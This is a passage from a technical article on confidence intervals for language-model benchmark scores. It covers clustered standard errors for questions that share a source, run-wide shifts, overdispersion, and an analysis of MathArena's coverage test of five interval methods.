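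Kott objects that the t adjustment is ad hoc because it is not based on how much the variance in Wilson's test fluctuates. Franco and colleagues found that the adjustment improved coverage, but a better estimate of the variance worked slightly better and widened the intervals by about the same amount on average. For that estimate, they estimated a single intraclass correlation for the whole survey and used it to calculate the design effect. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and would use Clopper–Pearson only when avoiding low coverage matters more than keeping the interval narrow.

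Their variance estimate has little benefit for an evaluator with one model and one benchmark, because its main advantage came from combining information across separately sampled parts of the population. Without such parts, and with the same number of runs on every question, the formula gives almost exactly s²/q.

Evaluators who have tested several models could also use a typical ρ for the benchmark instead of estimating it separately for each model. In Zhou and colleagues' data, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models included in their medians. Using the median ρ for every model would change the standard errors by at most about 9%, because the design effect with five runs varies only from 3.4 to 4.8.

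A borrowed ρ also makes it possible to calculate an interval when every run is correct and N* is 0/0, a case that Franco and colleagues left out of their simulation. With 30 questions, four runs and a ρ of 0.7, the 120 correct answers count as 39 trials, and the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%. The most cautious choice, a ρ of 1, counts each question once and reduces the lower limit to 88.6%. The three highest-scoring of the 14 models had a ρ between 0.59 and 0.66, so a benchmark's typical value would probably make the interval slightly too wide for very high scores.

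## Questions that share a source or vary together from run to run

Many benchmarks violate the question-SD interval's requirement that questions be independent draws. These include reading tests with several questions about one passage, mathematics benchmarks that generate many variants of one template, and coding benchmarks that take many tasks from one software repository.

A shared source makes the p_j of its questions similar, but the p_j stay the same when evaluators repeat the test with the same questions. The variance around fixed-set accuracy is therefore still W/(qn), provided the answers are independent given the p_j. A shift that affects a whole run, such as a change in how a provider serves the model, breaks that condition and adds to the variance for both fixed-set and population accuracy. Asking all the questions about a passage in one conversation can also break it, because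 one misreading can cause several wrong answers in the same run.

For population accuracy, shared sources matter even when every answer is independent given the p_j. Suppose a benchmark has G sources with m questions each, so that q = Gm. The variance in difficulty, B, then splits into B_s, the variance between sources, and B_w, the variance between questions from the same source. If a repeat draws new sources as well as new questions:

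variance around population accuracy = B_s/G + B_w/q + W/(qn)

Extra runs reduce only W/(qn). Extra questions from the same sources also reduce B_w/q, but only extra sources reduce B_s/G.

### The clustered standard error

The usual remedy is the clustered standard error from the previous section, with each source as a group of questions. In Miller's main formula, its square is:

clustered variance = s²/q + (1/q²) · Σ (p̂_i − score)(p̂_j − score)

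The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j from the same source. The term s²/q is the variance used in the question-SD interval. Each product in the sum is positive if the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both, and negative otherwise. If questions from one source are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel and s²/q remains. If the model has the same success rate on every question from a source, each source counts as a single observation. The sum can also be negative, for example if every passage has one easy and one hard question.

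The shorter version from the previous section becomes:

clustered variance = (1/q²) · Σ over sources (total of p̂_i − score in that source)²

It differs from Miller's main formula only in dividing by q instead of q−1 in s². *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long documents, uses this version where several questions share a context and multiplies it by G/(G−1) to correct for a small number of sources.

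Suppose the 30 questions in the shared example came from 10 passages, three from each. The model gave 79 correct answers, an average of 7.9 per passage.

| Passage | Correct runs out of 4 on each question | Total out of 12 | Difference from 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | +4.1 |
| D | 4, 4, 3 | 11 | +3.1 |
| E | 4, 4, 2 | 10 | +2.1 |
| F | 4, 3, 1 | 8 | +0.1 |
| G | 4, 2, 0 | 6 | −1.9 |
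| H | 4, 1, 0 | 5 | −2.9 |
| I | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | −4.9 |
| J | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −7.9 |

The squared differences, counting the first row three times, add up to 162.9. Dividing by 120² gives a variance of 0.0113 and a standard error of 10.6 points, compared with 7.6 points when evaluators ignore the passages. Multiplying the variance by 10/9 raises the standard error to 11.2 points. With 10 passages, the t quantile has 9 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.26 and the interval is 65.8% ± 25.4 points. The fixed-set interval is 65.8% ± 4.9 points however the questions are grouped.

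An evaluator might instead want to know how the model would do on new questions about the same 10 passages. The standard error then uses only the variation within passages, and in the example it comes to 5.3 points. Anglin raises this issue for text classifiers, asking whether users will apply them to people outside the original sample. If not, differences between people are not sampling noise.

The correction can be large on real benchmarks. Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three of them:

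| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Ignoring sources | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has far fewer questions per passage, which helps explain why its correction is small. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in the Llama 3 report were probably too narrow, and recommends publishing the number of sources next to the number of questions.

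### When there are few sources

When a benchmark has few sources, the clustered standard error is too small on average, because it is computed from deviations around a score that those same sources determine. With one source, the deviations add up to zero, so the estimated variance is also zero. The factor G/(G−1), where G is the number of sources, and the t quantile help with a handful of sources, but data from one source can't show how much sources differ.

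Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. They drew each source's success probability from a beta distribution around the model's overall accuracy, and varied the spread of that distribution between simulations. In small samples, neither the ordinary normal interval nor the clustered one had the right coverage. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the grouping, also had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the sources had the right coverage at every sample size.

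That comparison favours the Bayesian method because it used the model and priors that generated the data. Its intervals therefore have the right coverage by construction when averaged over those priors. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated accuracies that did not follow the assumed prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The evidence against the clustered normal interval on small benchmarks is therefore stronger than the evidence for the Bayesian replacement.

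Anglin's simulation of nested data covers another common case, a very accurate model tested on many items from each source. The sources were people, and the items were texts they wrote. The success probability varied from person to person, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the source-level intraclass correlation about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each.

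With about 30 texts per person, the Agresti–Coull interval had only about 65% coverage when it treated all the texts as independent. These are the results for 20 people:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull with an effective sample size | 93.0% |
| The same, with the t adjustment | 94.7% |
| Bootstrap of whole people | 91.7% |
| Bootstrap of people, then of each person's texts | 94.7% |

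Both bootstraps included one imaginary person with one correct and one wrong text, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow at high scores. With 30 texts per person, the coverage of the ordinary bootstrap that resamples whole people never reached 95%, and it was below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

The two-level bootstrap did well here partly by coincidence. It double-counts noise, which widens the interval by about 10% in this simulation, and the t quantile and small-sample factor would add almost exactly that much width with 20 people. With about three texts per person, the two-level intervals were wider than necessary. The t-adjusted Agresti–Coull and Wilson intervals had roughly the right coverage in both designs, and their extra width is based on the number of people.

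### Spreading a fixed number of questions over more sources

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Guang Qiu, a statistician at Florida State University, measured the effect of drawing a benchmark's problems from fewer sources. The main test uses GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu collected 64 answers to each problem from a small mathematics model, then simulated evaluations with 100 problems and 16 answers per problem. Qiu used the model's accuracy over the whole pool of problems as the true value.

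Every simulated evaluation had the same number of problems and the same mix of difficulty. Only the number of templates changed:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
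| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The interval that treated problems as independent was between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. Differences between templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in success between variants, so the tenth variant of a template added little information. Resampling templates helped, but an evaluation with 10 templates had only three or four at each difficulty level, too few to estimate how much templates vary.

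Qiu instead estimates the variation between sources from other data. A pilot sample, built from 15 original questions that the test evaluations did not use, gave a source-level intraclass correlation of 0.74. For 10 variants per template, the design effect formula then gives √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Across the three concentrated designs, the widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage.

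The same factor was less accurate as a forecast of how much the spread would grow. It predicted that 10 templates would give 2.77 times the standard deviation of 100 templates, but the measured ratio on new problems was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of sources. In fact, the evaluations with 100 templates used up much of the available pool, which made their scores steadier than the formula allows. For a benchmark drawn without repeats from G_all sources with m_all questions each, the variance is:

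(1 − G/G_all)·B_s/G + (1 − m/m_all)·B_w/q + W/(qn)

The factors in brackets shrink to zero as the evaluation uses up the pool. Applying this formula within each difficulty level gave a predicted ratio of 3.49. But the right factor for widening an interval without this correction is 2.77, because the ordinary standard error also assumes an unlimited pool.

The method also worked on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems and simulated evaluations with 40 tasks. Repositories differ much less than templates, and the median source-level intraclass correlation was 0.034. Even a correlation this small reduces precision when each repository supplies many tasks. Forty random tasks gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, while 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave 9.0 points. The two-repository design was about as precise as 26 random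 tasks.

| Repositories × tasks | Coverage, resampling whole repositories |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

With a single repository, resampling whole repositories draws the same 40 tasks every time, so the interval has zero width. This is much worse than ignoring the repositories, which gave 83% coverage in that design. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals using a value estimated from 10 other systems, coverage on the concentrated designs was 94% to 95%. Results from only three earlier systems predicted the typical increase in spread almost as well.

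A borrowed intraclass correlation describes a typical system and may not fit a particular one. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. Many of these systems share agents or underlying models, so a new system that works differently could fall outside that range. Qiu tested only one model on GSM-Symbolic, so those results don't show that one model's pilot data can serve for another. The GSM-Symbolic pilot also needed 2,560 answers, more than the 1,600 in a single evaluation, so a pilot is worth the money only if evaluators reuse the estimate or already have earlier results.

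The correction also failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. These results looked slightly better in an earlier version of the analysis, which split the templates by difficulty level. Easy and hard versions of the same original question could fall on both sides of that split, so the test data were not really new. Splitting by original question fixed this and barely changed the results for average accuracy.

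### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Qiu also applied the formula to MATH-500, which has no source labels, by grouping its problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Each simulated evaluation took all the problems from 12 of these groups. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the actual factor was 2.87. Widening the intervals raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

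This happened because some simulated evaluations contained more hard problems than others, although it looks like the pattern from shared templates. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage without widening. The design effect formula works for any grouping that explains variance, so a good fit can't show that problems resemble each other because they share a source.

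Evaluators should therefore group questions by something that would change if they built the benchmark again. If every edition of an exam has the same mix of easy and hard problems, they should not group by difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical intraclass correlation between tasks from one repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, so difficulty explained much of the apparent effect of repositories.

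### Shifts that affect a whole run

Clustering by source does not account for a shift that changes the scores on many unrelated questions in the same run. The cause could be a change in the provider's software, a server fault that cuts answers short, or a grading model that is stricter on one day than another.

Let τ be the standard deviation, from run to run, of the model's expected score on the benchmark. If each run has its own independent shift, the average of a single run varies around fixed-set accuracy with variance W/q + τ². Averaging n runs gives:

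variance around fixed-set accuracy = W/(qn) + τ²/n

Adding questions reduces W/(qn) but not τ²/n. The shift multiplies the variance by 1 + qτ²/W, so it matters most on large benchmarks. The table shows the effect when τ is 1 percentage point, W is 0.075 as in the shared example, and there are 4 runs.

| Questions | Standard error without shifts | Standard error with shifts | Increase in variance |
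|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.50 points | 2.55 points | 4% |
| 100 | 1.37 points | 1.46 points | 13% |
| 300 | 0.79 points | 0.94 points | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.43 points | 0.66 points | 133% |

Evaluators can ignore a shift of this size on a 30-question benchmark, but on a 1,000-question benchmark it would reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% per-question interval to about 80%.

The variance for population accuracy should also include τ²/n. The question-SD interval omits this term because a shift that raises every p̂_j equally leaves the differences between them, and therefore s, unchanged. The relative effect is smaller because the population variance is larger. With 1,000 questions like those in the example, the shift would add about 14%.

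If all n runs take place under the same conditions, they share one shift, and averaging does not reduce it. The extra variance is then τ² instead of τ²/n, and comparing the runs does not reveal the shift. Four runs on one afternoon may therefore agree closely and still differ from the model's average over several weeks.

### Checking the run averages

When shifts differ between runs, they make the run averages vary more than chance on individual questions would. Evaluators can look for this in three steps:

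1. Compute the average score of each run and the variance of those n averages, with divisor n−1.
2. Compute Ŵ/q, the variance that the averages should have if there are no shifts.
3. Subtract Ŵ/q from the observed variance to estimate τ².

With four runs, this check is weak because a variance estimated from four numbers is very imprecise. If there are no shifts, the ratio of the observed to the expected variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, divided by 3. This ratio exceeds 2.6 by chance 5% of the time, so only a larger ratio would be good evidence of a shift. In the shared example, the run averages should have a standard deviation of about 5 points if there are no shifts, so the observed standard deviation would have to be above 8 to be good evidence of one.

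Even on a large benchmark, four runs are usually too few to detect a shift that matters. With 1,000 questions and a τ of 1 point, the true ratio is 2.33, but the observed ratio exceeds 2.6 in only about a third of four-run evaluations. Evaluators would need about 18 runs to detect the shift 80% of the time. An unremarkable result from four runs is therefore not a good reason to assume that τ is zero.

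An interval calculated from the run averages would account for the shifts, but with four runs its multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96. On the 1,000-question benchmark, the typical margin would be about 2 points, compared with 1.3 if the true variance were known.

### Evidence from repeated runs

The 23 repeats of the tool-use evaluation, whose scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, may be an example of such shifts. With 95 tasks and an average of 69.4%, independent answers could produce a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points, and only if every task were equally hard. If W were half its maximum, they would produce 3.3 points. The regenerated grading criteria could have made some runs stricter than others. But with only 23 runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 7.6 points.

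Other results are close to what independent answers would produce. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems and saw accuracy move by 2 to 3 points between runs. The average intraclass correlation was 0.68. At that value, chance variation on individual problems would by itself give a model with 60% accuracy a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between runs. Their statistical model had no term for a shift affecting a whole run, and the version of the intraclass correlation they used removes such shifts before measuring agreement, so a high value doesn't show that the shifts were absent.

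*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) collected many more runs. It tested 12 models, and 10 ways of prompting one model, on six tasks with 50 to 109 items each, with a target of 30 runs per combination. It divided the variance in item scores among the task, the system, the item and other factors. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% of the variance when comparing models and 1.2% when comparing prompting methods.

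Run averages would differ a little even if the answers were independent. This would account for about 0.3% of the variance if the noise were spread evenly over the items, or up to about 0.6% if most of the noise came from the two 50-item tasks. The figure for models is therefore close to what chance would produce, while the figure for prompting methods is higher.

Even these small percentages can matter, because they are shares of the variance of a single answer, which is far larger than the variance of a benchmark score. At 50% accuracy, a single answer has a variance of 0.25, so a τ of 1 point would account for 0.04% of it, and an excess of 0.3% would correspond to a τ of about 2.7 points. *ReasonBENCH* shows that run-wide shifts explain little of why a model gets a particular item right or wrong, but it can't rule out shifts large enough to dominate the error bar on a 1,000-question benchmark.

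Potatmitis and colleagues also found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. They suggest providers' request batching and infrastructure differences as possible causes, but tested neither. Both could affect each answer separately or many answers together, so the variation at temperature zero does not show whether answers vary independently.

### Overdispersion

Some studies find that repeated results vary more than a binomial model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Buran and Čadek studied this in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, using AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. They started from a Rasch model, which predicts the chance of success from one number for the model's ability and one for the task's difficulty. They then replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, which adds a parameter for overdispersion.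 This fitted the data much better. The models' ranking hardly changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI systems rediscover known security flaws. It reports that a beta-binomial version of the Rasch model predicted results much better than a binomial one, and takes this as confirmation that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

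Overdispersion of this kind is not evidence of run-wide shifts. If a model is unusually good at geometry for its overall ability, it will solve geometry problems more often than the Rasch model predicts in run after run. The counts will then look overdispersed even if the runs on each problem are independent given the true p_j. Counts follow a beta-binomial distribution when each p_j comes from a beta distribution and the runs are independent given p_j. In that case, W/(qn) is still the right variance for fixed-set accuracy.

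Run-wide shifts that are independent from one run to the next would not produce this overdispersion. The runs of any one question would still be independent and have the same average chance of success, so the number of correct runs on that question would be binomial. Evaluators can detect such shifts only by comparing different questions within the same run, and counts of correct runs per question don't preserve that information. Shifts that last for several runs can cause overdispersion, but evaluators can't use the counts alone to distinguish them from a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. To do that, they need to keep the result of every run on every question, along with the time of each request.

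## MathArena's coverage test of five intervals

MathArena's researchers compared five intervals by simulating repeat evaluations of the models on their platform. The pooled normal interval's coverage came closest to the nominal level, even though its variance is too large for a fixed set of questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports the comparison in an appendix and gives it as the reason for keeping that interval.

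MathArena was using this interval before the test compared it with four alternatives. The platform's first paper, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), treated each answer as an independent trial and counted four answers per question.

### The item response model

A coverage test requires knowing the true accuracy. The researchers took success probabilities from a statistical model of their leaderboard results and treated those as the truth. They had also considered running the same models on the same benchmarks many times, but this would have cost too much.

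The model comes from item response theory, a method for analysing tests whose questions differ in difficulty. It gives each language model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty d and a discrimination α. The probability that the language model solves the question is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its probability of success is 50%. Discrimination (α) controls how fast that probability changes as ability moves above or below the difficulty. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example question with α of about 2.45. The same two models would solve that question 92% and 8% of the time, so it separates them much better.

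This is called a two-parameter model because each question has two numbers. The one-parameter version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. Good evidence supports letting discrimination vary. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), it varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

MathArena fits the two-parameter model because it does not run every language model on every benchmark. The fitted probabilities stand in for the missing results, and their average over all questions gives each language model an overall score. The researchers estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable.

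### The simulation and its results

The test included every pairing of a model with a benchmark on which it had at least four runs per question. For each pair, the researchers did the following:

1. They took the fitted probability p_j for each question and used the average as the true fixed-set accuracy.
2. They simulated four independent runs of every question.
3. They computed the five intervals and recorded which ones contained the true accuracy.
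4. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with the same questions and probabilities.

The table shows coverage at the 95% level. The last column compares the variance used for each interval with the correct variance, W/(qn), when the questions differ in difficulty.

| Interval | Coverage | Average variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled normal | 95.99% | Too large |
| Wilson | 98.83% | Too large |
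| Per-question plug-in | 87.75% | Too small by a quarter |
| Jeffreys-smoothed | 98.54% | Too large if most questions are very easy or very hard |
| Question-SD | 96.80% | Far too large |

The coverage for each pair comes from 1,000 simulations, so its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The overall figures are more precise because they combine many pairs, so simulation noise is unlikely to explain the differences between intervals.

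These figures cover only fixed-set accuracy, since the questions never changed. That disadvantages the question-SD interval, which is meant for population accuracy. The figures also don't include the corrected per-question interval.

### What the variance formulas explain

If the score followed a normal distribution and the (n−1)/n bias were the plug-in's only problem, coverage with four runs would be:

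| Nominal level | Plug-in coverage from the bias alone |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 95% | 91% |
| 99% | 97% |

The 87.75% in the test is about 3 points below the 91% in this table. Noise in the variance estimate accounts for part of the difference. Evaluations in which all four runs agree on every question can add to it, because the interval then has zero width.

The Wilson result also fits the theory, because pooling inflates the variance by a factor of 1/(1−ρ). If every pair had the same ρ and scores were approximately normal, 98.83% coverage would correspond to a ρ of about 0.40 and a variance about 65% too large. By the same reasoning, the smoothed interval's 98.54% corresponds to a variance about 55% too large. With four runs, smoothing inflates the variance by that much when W is about 0.08.

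The other two results are harder to explain. At a ρ of 0.40, the pooled normal interval should also have almost 99% coverage, but it had 95.99% in the test. The question-SD interval's variance would be 3.7 times too large, which should give almost 100% coverage, but it had 96.80%.

### Why pooling came closest to 95%

The pooled normal and Wilson intervals differ substantially only when the score is close to 0% or 100%, or when there are very few answers, so the 2.8-point gap in their coverage probably comes mainly from extreme scores.

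With independent trials, the Wilson interval's average coverage is close to 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives 95.3% for 20 trials, compared with 85.1% for the normal interval. If differences in difficulty had been negligible in MathArena's test, the Wilson interval's coverage should have been near 95%, but it was 98.83%.

The likely explanation is that two errors cancel. On benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty, the pooled normal interval is too wide and almost always contains the true accuracy. When a model is close to perfect, the interval often shrinks to little or no width and misses the true accuracy.

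Suppose a model has a 99% chance of solving each of 30 questions. With four runs per question, it gets all 120 answers right about 30% of the time (0.99¹²⁰). The pooled normal interval is then the single point 100%, which misses the true accuracy of 99%, so coverage is about 70%. If coverage is near 100% on five other benchmarks, the average over all six matches the nominal 95%, even though the interval is badly calibrated on each one.

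This explanation can be compared with all five published figures, though *Beyond Benchmarks* does not test it. In an example of a mixed benchmark, the model always solves 12 questions, never solves 8, and solves the other 10 half the time, so ρ is 0.66. The table gives each interval's coverage on this benchmark and on the near-perfect one, then the average if seven pairs in eight are mixed and one is near-perfect.

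| Interval | Mixed | Near-perfect | Seven-to-one average | MathArena's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled normal | 99.9% | 69.9% | 96.2% | 95.99% |
| Wilson | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 98.83% |
| Per-question plug-in | 90.5% | 69.3% | 87.8% | 87.75% |
| Jeffreys-smoothed | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 98.54% |
| Question-SD | 100.0% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 96.80% |

Two imaginary benchmarks are enough to reproduce every published figure to within 0.7 points. Cancelling errors could therefore have produced the results, but the match doesn't show that they did, because other mixtures could fit equally well.

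The corrected per-question interval would have had about 94% coverage on the mixed benchmark but still only about 70% on the near-perfect one. Its seven-to-one average would be about 91%, further from 95% than the pooled normal interval's average, even though the corrected interval is much better calibrated on the mixed benchmark.

### How extreme the scores were

The explanation depends on how many pairs had extreme true accuracies. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports best scores of 97% on AIME and HMMT, two high-school competitions, which is less extreme than the accuracy in the example. With 30 equally difficult questions, the pooled normal interval has about 87% coverage at 97% accuracy.

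Very low scores are easier to find. One model scored 0.0% on ArXivLean, where models write computer-checked proofs of recent research results. The four models that MathArena used to select the 12 Apex problems failed every attempt, so each started with 0 correct answers out of 48. If a model's true success probability on each problem were 0.5%, it would fail all 48 attempts 79% of the time. The pooled normal interval would then have only about 21% coverage.

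The formula for the fitted probabilities never gives exactly 0 or 1, so it can also create misses that hardly matter. Suppose the fitted probability is 0.9999 on each of 30 questions. In 98.8% of simulations, all 120 answers are correct and the interval is the single point 100%. The test counts this as a miss, although the interval is wrong by only 0.01 percentage points. Coverage for this pair is therefore about 1%. If 4% of pairs were like this and the rest had 100% coverage, the average would be 96%.

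Both mixtures give roughly the published figure for the pooled normal interval, but their practical consequences differ. An interval that often misses by a full point on a benchmark with near-perfect scores could mislead someone comparing the best models, while a miss of 0.01 points would not. Coverage for each pair and the typical size of the misses would distinguish the two cases.

Coverage at other nominal levels can also test the seven-to-one mixture. Under that mixture, the pooled normal interval has about 93% coverage at a nominal 80% and 96% at a nominal 99%. Coverage barely rises because a larger multiplier can't widen an interval whose estimated standard error is zero. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives exact figures only for the 95% level, but its calibration chart plots coverage against the nominal level. If the chart's pooled normal curve stayed close to the ideal line from 80% to 99%,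 that would be evidence against the mixture.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* points out that nominal coverage on average can be preferable to a guaranteed minimum. A platform that wants one simple formula for every score could reasonably choose one by its average coverage. But readers can see whether a score is 55% or 100%, and coverage averaged over both doesn't show how far to trust the interval for either.

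### Whether the fitted probabilities vary enough between questions

The test also depends on how well the fitted probabilities match the real ones. If the fitted probabilities are too similar across questions, W is too large and B is too small, even if the average accuracy is right. Simulated scores then vary more than real scores would, which lowers the coverage of the pooled intervals in the test.

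This can also happen when accuracy is nearly perfect. Suppose the model always solves 29 questions and solves the last one 70% of the time. The accuracy is again 99%, but the pooled normal interval has 76% coverage instead of 70%.

A two-parameter model can miss some of the variation because, on every question and whatever the subject, it gives language models with higher ability a higher fitted probability of answering correctly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined where this pattern fails, using results for 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

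One of the tasks asks who is lying in a short story. The language model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. The two have similar overall scores on the task, but a two-parameter statistical model has to give one of them the higher probability of a correct answer on all 250 questions.

Luo and colleagues also describe two language models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers, although one was right and the other wrong on 2,158 questions. Some of those disagreements could be due to chance, because the data have only one result per question for each model. A test on results left out of the fitting gives stronger evidence. Using a sample of 100 language models, the researchers started with a statistical model that already accounted for each language model's performance by task and correct answer.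 Adding a term for how well particular language models suit particular questions improved the predictions in all ten trials. The average log loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 0.354 to 0.332.

A preference for "Yes" or "No" is less relevant to MathArena, where most answers are numbers, expressions or proofs, but the order of the models also changed between competitions. In Balunovic and colleagues' results, a version of Qwen3 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 22.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 30 points on HMMT. On BRUMO, the same version of Qwen3 scored 45.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.8%. Each score came from 120 answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A technical fault could have caused the low score, but a two-parameter statistical model still couldn't reproduce the pattern.

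Repeated runs on AIME 2025 suggest that real questions may vary more than the fitted ones. *model aime2025 cot*, a results page that accompanies Wang's paper on evaluation noise, splits each score's standard error into one part due to the questions and another due to the model's answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, these are 6.8 and 4.3 points, which gives a ρ of 0.71. Across the nine highest-scoring models in the table, ρ ranges from about 0.56 to 0.75. Even at the low end, the pooled interval should have more than 99.5% coverage when the score is not extreme.

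Those values are higher than the 0.40 that Wilson's coverage would suggest if all pairs were alike. The comparison is rough because the models differ and MathArena's figure covers several benchmarks. A few pairs with unusually low Wilson coverage could also lower the average coverage and make ρ look smaller than it is.

Maximum likelihood can cause an error in the opposite direction. If every model above some ability always solves a question and every model below it always fails, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination grows. The fitted probabilities then approach 0 and 1, even if the real ones are 0.05 and 0.95. This makes the questions look too different from each other and makes W too small.

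Standard methods can limit this problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that maximum-likelihood fits were usually unstable at its scale unless something restrained extreme values. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* used prior distributions to keep its estimates stable. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes its method only as maximum likelihood.

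The fitted probabilities could therefore vary too little if the fit misses differences between models, which would make the pooled intervals look less conservative than they are. They could also vary too much because of overfitting, which would have the opposite effect. The evidence from Luo and colleagues and from AIME 2025 makes too little variation more likely for scores in the middle of the range, but it is not conclusive for MathArena's benchmarks.

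The researchers checked their item response model in other ways. A version with equal discrimination ranked the language models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When they removed one family of benchmarks at a time, nine of the top ten models always stayed in the top ten. These checks support the leaderboard's ranking, but they don't test whether the probabilities vary by the right amount between questions. An item response model can rank language models correctly and still get that variation wrong.

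MathArena's earlier data could provide a more direct test. Balunovic and colleagues collected 100 solutions per problem from each of four models and computed 25 scores per model, each based on four runs. They plotted the scores for HMMT and concluded that the narrow spread supported averaging over four runs, but they did not report how often an interval contained the 100-run average. A simulation that used the 100-run success rates as its true probabilities would preserve each model's strengths and weaknesses, and the sampling error in those rates would be small.

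### Runs that share a fault

The simulated runs are independent once the probabilities are fixed, so the test leaves out shifts that affect a whole run.

For scores in the middle of the range, the pooled interval's extra width gives some protection against such shifts, which a per-question interval lacks. On the mixed benchmark above, the pooled variance is about three times W/(qn). This pooled variance would be correct if each run also had its own independent shift with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The pooled interval loses this protection when nearly every answer is correct, because its estimated variance is then close to zero.

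Faults that affect every run equally are a different problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes several that the researchers later fixed. They originally allowed 20 tool calls per problem on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming problems. Raising the limit to 200 doubled DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%. In another case, the phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early.

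Repeating an evaluation with the same limit or prompt would reproduce the low score, so the variation between runs would not reveal the problem. A confidence interval from those runs describes the model's accuracy under that setup. Even if it has exactly 95% coverage for that accuracy, it can be far from the accuracy the model would have with a better setup.

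## Why other coverage tests give different rankings

Coverage tests published in 2026 give very different results for the same interval. For a nominal 95% Wilson interval, MathArena's test gave 98.83% coverage. Arawjo found 95.3% in simulated evaluations with one run per question. Zhou and colleagues found at least 99.6% for accuracy on a fixed set of questions and at most 71.5% for accuracy on new ones. The variance formulas explain most of these differences, but not why the pooled normal interval did well in MathArena's test.

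### One simulation with both targets

Zhou and colleagues simulated repeat evaluations of three of their models. For each model, they chose a beta distribution for the p_j that matched the W and B they had measured. They generated 1,000 evaluations, each with 99 newly drawn success probabilities and five independent runs per question. The mean of the 99 probabilities was the true fixed-set accuracy, and the mean of the beta distribution was the true population accuracy.

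The table gives each interval's range of coverage across the three models and its average width in percentage points. ρ was 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.76 for Qwen-Plus and 0.96 for Qwen-Turbo.

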